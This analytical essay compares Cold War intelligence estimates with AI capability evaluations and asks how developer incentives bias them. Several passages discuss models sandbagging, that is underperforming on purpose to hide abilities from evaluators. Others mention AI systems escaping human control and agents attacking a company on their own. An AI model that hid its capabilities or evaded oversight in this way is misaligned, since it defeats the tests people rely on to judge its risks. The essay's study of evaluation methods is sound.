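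The missile gap and the Manhattan Project both support a warning about races with rivals who aren't racing. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, but in 1942 Germany decided against a crash programme. In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to deter a surprise attack by Soviet missiles, most of which didn't exist. In both cases, overestimating a rival probably helped to speed up a dangerous technology.

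In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) applies this lesson to a possible American government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She fears that such a project would take reckless risks if it overestimated China's progress. She points out that people were too quick to call DeepSeek's R1 model a "Sputnik moment" in January 2025, since later analysis suggested that existing trends would have predicted its performance. She proposes strictly separating the people who track foreign AI from those who build AI at home, because the builders could exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.

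The missile-gap figures give a rough idea of how much this might help. In August 1960, relying on the CIA, which did not buy missiles, instead of the Air Force would have cut the error in the forecast for mid-1961 by about a quarter and the error for mid-1963 by about half.

The comparison holds almost completely for estimating what a rival's unreleased AI can do, which is ordinary intelligence work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests monitoring chip smuggling, the most important researchers and the electricity that data centres use. These are indirect signs, like the construction crews that analysts expected to find at Soviet launch sites. The task changes once anyone can download the model, as was the case when the American government tested DeepSeek's.

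*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) borrows from intelligence for a different purpose, detecting AI systems that have escaped human control after release. It cites a CIA handbook's warning that analysts see what they expect to see and dismiss what doesn't fit. It argues that AI risk researchers are prone to the same "framework lock-in" because they assume that laboratory results will carry over to real-world use. This is a fair criticism of capability tests, but it applies to honest evaluators as much as to those with a stake in the result.

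### The objection that nuclear parallels mislead

Khlaaf and Myers West discuss capability tests directly and reject the parallel with the nuclear arms race. They argue that AI is a tool for automation or decision support, not a weapon in itself. A physical weapon's effects can also be demonstrated tangibly, while claims about software are hard to check, partly because companies have sometimes hidden how much of the work people were doing.

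The break-in at Hugging Face weakens the first of these arguments, since the agents attacked a real company without a person directing each step. The argument about tangible weapons is only half right, because access matters more than tangibility. Soviet missiles were tangible, yet American analysts forecast dozens of times too many because they couldn't see where the missiles were. An AI evaluator who has the model can test it thousands of times, but Khlaaf and Myers West are right that outsiders often see only what a company chooses to show them.

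Although they reject some nuclear comparisons, they want AI to follow the example of nuclear safety, in which public bodies decided how much risk was acceptable and engineers then had to meet a numerical limit. The strictest of the standard safety levels they cite allows a system to fail on at most one in 10,000 demands. If a legislature set a threshold like that before testing began, a developer couldn't move it after seeing the score, but the developer could still limit elicitation.

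They also compare AI tests unfavourably with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against stated requirements, not vehicles in general. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could likewise name the attacker and the harm they have in mind. But a standard meant to show that a machine is dependable could badly understate danger, because an attacker who can safely retry may need only one success from a system that an army would reject for usually failing.

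### Seven differences and their effect on bias

The two kinds of assessment differ in ways that could make incentive bias larger or smaller:

| Feature | Estimate of a foreign weapon | Assessment of an AI system | Effect of the difference on incentive bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the object | Fragments, collected at a distance | The developer has all of it, and outsiders see what it allows | Shrinks it for assessors with good access |
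| Repeatable tests | Rare | Cheap for many tasks | Shrinks it for scores, much less for verdicts |
| Outside replication | Other agencies, often using the same reports | Possible for anyone with the same version | Shrinks it if the second team works independently |
| Concealment | By a rival government | Possibly by the developer or the system | Enlarges it when the principal is the one hiding something |
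| Speed of change | Years | Months | Mostly enlarges it |
| Maker of the object | A rival | Usually the principal | Enlarges it |
| Later discovery of the truth | Common, though slow | Common for underestimates, rare for overestimates | Enlarges it for overestimates |

Repeated tests leave less room for disagreement about a score. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs, the standard error is about 10 percentage points after 20 runs and about 2 points after 500. The missile analysts had nothing similar, so they filled the gaps with assumptions. But extra runs don't correct a score that is too low because of poor elicitation, nor do they show what a score means outside the test. Interests should therefore influence AI scores less than they influenced missile counts, but they may influence the verdicts just as much.

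Replication helps only if the second team could have reached a different answer. Foreign agencies mostly agreed with American ones about Iraq in 2002, but they had shared reports. AI evaluators who use the same benchmark or scaffold can make the same errors. If two teams each miss a capability 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If they always miss it for the same reason, both miss it 30% of the time, and the second report makes readers more confident without giving them new information. Many teams can test a released model, but they usually need the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

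In the historical cases, the governments that hid weapons were rivals of the government that paid for the estimate, whereas an AI company can be the principal and also have something to hide. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, which helps them distinguish civilian fuel from material for a bomb. Inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted. She is writing about treaties, but an outsider who wants to know how hard a company tried to elicit a capability has a similar problem and must rely on the company's own logs.

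The Air Force had a stake in the number of Soviet missiles but no control over it. The closest historical parallel to a developer assessing its own model is the American command in Vietnam, which estimated the results of its own campaign. A developer has more control than the command did, because it trains the model, chooses which version outsiders test and can decide when testing stops. This difference in control probably increases incentive bias more than any other difference in the table.

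American agencies took almost four years to correct their estimates of the missile gap. A company may replace a model within months, so a biased estimate can serve its purpose before anyone corrects it. But assessors in a fast-moving field also build a track record sooner. An agency may get only a few chances in a decade to judge whether a country has a secret weapons programme, while an evaluator could assess ten models in two years. If evaluators published probabilities, outsiders could begin to see whose estimates were consistently too high or too low.

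An overestimate of an AI system's capabilities may never be exposed. After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors could search for the weapons and report that there were none, but nobody can search a model in the same way and confirm that a capability is absent. An underestimate is easier to expose, because a later team with better tools can demonstrate what the earlier one missed. Assessors who mainly fear embarrassment therefore have some reason to estimate high, as Kissinger thought CIA analysts did during the Vietnam War. But a developer has a more immediate reason to welcome a low estimate, and may have sold the product for months before anyone proves the estimate wrong.

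### What a failed test shows about a hidden ability

Team B suggested that the Soviet Navy might already have a new way of finding American submarines, although the agencies had no evidence of a working system. Similarly, an evaluator can argue that a model that fails a test might still have the capability and be sandbagging. This is the closest parallel between the two fields, and simple arithmetic shows when the reasoning works.

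Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Suppose also that a model with the capability fails the test half the time, whether through bad luck, poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance, and that a model without it always fails. Among 1,000 such models, 100 have the capability and 50 of those fail, along with all 900 that lack it. The chance that a model that failed has the capability is therefore 50 in 950, or about 5.3%, which is roughly half the evaluator's initial estimate but not close to zero.

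Different failure rates give different answers, starting from the same 10%:

| Test | Capable models that fail | Incapable models that fail | Probability of the capability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, ordinary elicitation | 50% | 100% | 5.3% |
| Hard task, very thorough elicitation | 10% | 100% | 1.1% |
| Hard task, perfect hiding | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Easy task that most harmless models pass | 60% | 20% | 25% |

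A failure raises suspicion only if capable models are more likely to fail than incapable ones. When every incapable model fails, capable models can't fail more often, so even perfect hiding leaves the probability at 10%. But if a model solves difficult problems in a subject and fails an easy one that most harmless models pass, deliberate underperformance becomes a more likely explanation. To make this argument, an evaluator needs to know how often harmless models fail the same easy problem, since they also make odd mistakes.

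Team B's argument needed a navy with a secret system to be more likely to leave the agencies without evidence than a navy without one, which is hard to believe. Its better argument was that the Soviets were interested in alternatives to sonar, and they were. Hackaday's *Hide Silent, Hide Deep* (2020) lists work on magnetic detection, on the low-frequency noise of a submarine's wake and on radar that could pick up slight disturbances at the surface. It adds that the CIA didn't rule out a Soviet system for detecting antineutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor gives off, even though there was no evidence of one. But an agency can decline to rule something out while thinking it very improbable.

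Soviet leaders seem to have made a similar mistake about the United States. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed America would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. That belief apparently contributed to its decision to break the treaty and build the largest biological weapons programme in history.

Independent evidence of concealment can justify much more suspicion than a failed test. Suppose auditors examining records of a model's reasoning would find signs of deliberate underperformance in 40% of capable models and, by mistake, in 5% of incapable ones. Finding such signs would raise the probability that a model is capable from 10% to 47%. It would also make a failed test less reassuring, because a model that hides its ability will fail more often. If capable models with these signs fail 90% of the time, a failure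 lowers the probability only from 47% to 44%.

AI evaluators have an advantage over Team B because they can measure some of these rates. A laboratory can train a model to underperform and count how often its tests expose the hidden ability. American analysts couldn't build secret Soviet submarine detectors and count how often their own searches missed them. Where nobody has made such measurements, an evaluator who would welcome an alarming answer can assume that capable models nearly always hide their abilities, and a developer can assume that they never do.

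Someone can decide to be cautious without treating the failure as suspicious. If they consider a missed danger 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a 5.3% probability is still just high enough to justify acting. A government could therefore delay a launch after a failed test while agreeing that the failure was mildly reassuring.

### Competing hypotheses, footnotes and rival teams

Intelligence agencies have developed several methods to stop analysts from settling on one answer too early. Bollinger and colleagues point to three of them as correctives for AI risk analysis: checking key assumptions, using red teams, and the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The last would require a developer to list "the model is capable but we tested it badly" alongside "the model is incapable" and look for evidence that distinguishes the two.

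There is little evidence that this makes estimates more accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts who had recently learned the method and to others from the same cohort who hadn't. Those who used the method gave less consistent probabilities and were marginally less accurate. Whitesmith (2019) found that it didn't reduce confirmation bias in an intelligence scenario. Both studies used artificial problems, so the method might do better in an assessment that lasts for weeks. The participants also had no client to please, but the method did no better in the expert-witness experiment, where participants were told they had a client.

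Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, note that the method departs from Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the calculations above, when one explanation starts out much more likely than another. This weakness matters especially for rare capabilities. A failed test is compatible with both an incapable model and a capable one that the test missed, so an analyst who only looks for inconsistencies may rate the two explanations about equally. The correct probabilities are about 95% for an incapable model and 5% for a capable one, mainly because the model was nine times as likely to be incapable before the test. Dhami and colleagues find the method's popularity surprising, given how little research supports it.

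Simple statistics may help more. Researchers have made groups' estimates more accurate by correcting probabilities that don't add up and then averaging them, giving more weight to people whose answers were more consistent. If an assessor gives a 60% chance that a model has a dangerous capability and a 55% chance that it doesn't, the total is 115%, and rescaling to 100% gives about 52% and 48%. Averaging reduces errors that differ between assessors but not a bias they share. If a developer's five assessors all estimate 10 points too low, their average will also be 10 points too low.

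Developers could easily copy the dissenting footnote, which lets readers see who disagreed and lets historians check everyone's accuracy later. A developer's report that printed the probabilities of staff who disagreed would show whether managers had overruled the safety team. Dissenters aren't necessarily right, since the Army and the Air Force dissented from the August 1960 missile estimate in opposite directions.

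Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a stronger form of dissent for a government AGI project, based on a procedure at the American nuclear regulator. When an employee raises a technical objection, a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews it, and the employee can appeal. Someone else can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous, which matters because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. She wants the procedure to resolve disagreements as well as record them. Seeking agreement can weaken an objection, as in Vietnam, where the CIA's wish for an agreed figure led it to accept terms close to the military's. Publishing the original objection with the outcome would let readers judge any compromise.

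She also wants the people who estimate risk to be separate from those who manage it. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, called for a clear distinction between the two jobs but not for fully separate staff, because separation might stop the two groups from communicating. The research on bond ratings gives her position some support, since of two teams inside one agency, the one further from the sale was more accurate. But a separate internal team would still work for the developer.

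One of the intelligence practices she recommends has a measured benefit. In its first year, CRITIC, a channel for urgent warnings set up in 1959, cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. But the channel sped up biased warnings as much as accurate ones.

Rival teams could work better for AI than they did in 1976. The political scientist Richard Betts later argued that Team B and the CIA's analysts had partly been discussing different things. Soviet plans for fighting a war were clearly offensive, as Team B stressed, but this didn't show that Soviet leaders wanted a war. AI evaluators can have the same problem if one team describes capability and the other propensity. But unlike the CIA's analysts and Team B, they can settle an argument by agreeing in advance on a precise claim, such as that a particular version of a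 model will complete a simulated attack at least once in 20 attempts with 50 million tokens each, and letting a referee run the test.

That is a reason to try rival teams, but it doesn't show that they improve accuracy. George H. W. Bush, who had approved the 1976 exercise, concluded that the process it started could be manipulated for purposes other than accuracy.

Older AI models would make a proper trial of these methods possible. Researchers could give groups of evaluators only the test results available when a model came out, and ask for the probability that it had each of several capabilities. Some groups would work as usual, some would analyze competing hypotheses and some would face a rival team. The researchers would exclude anyone who remembered the outcome, then score the remaining answers against what better elicitation has since shown the model could do. They could also tell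 half of each group that the developer was paying, to see whether any of the methods reduced incentive bias. Intelligence agencies would find such a trial much harder to run, because they have few settled cases and much of their evidence is secret.
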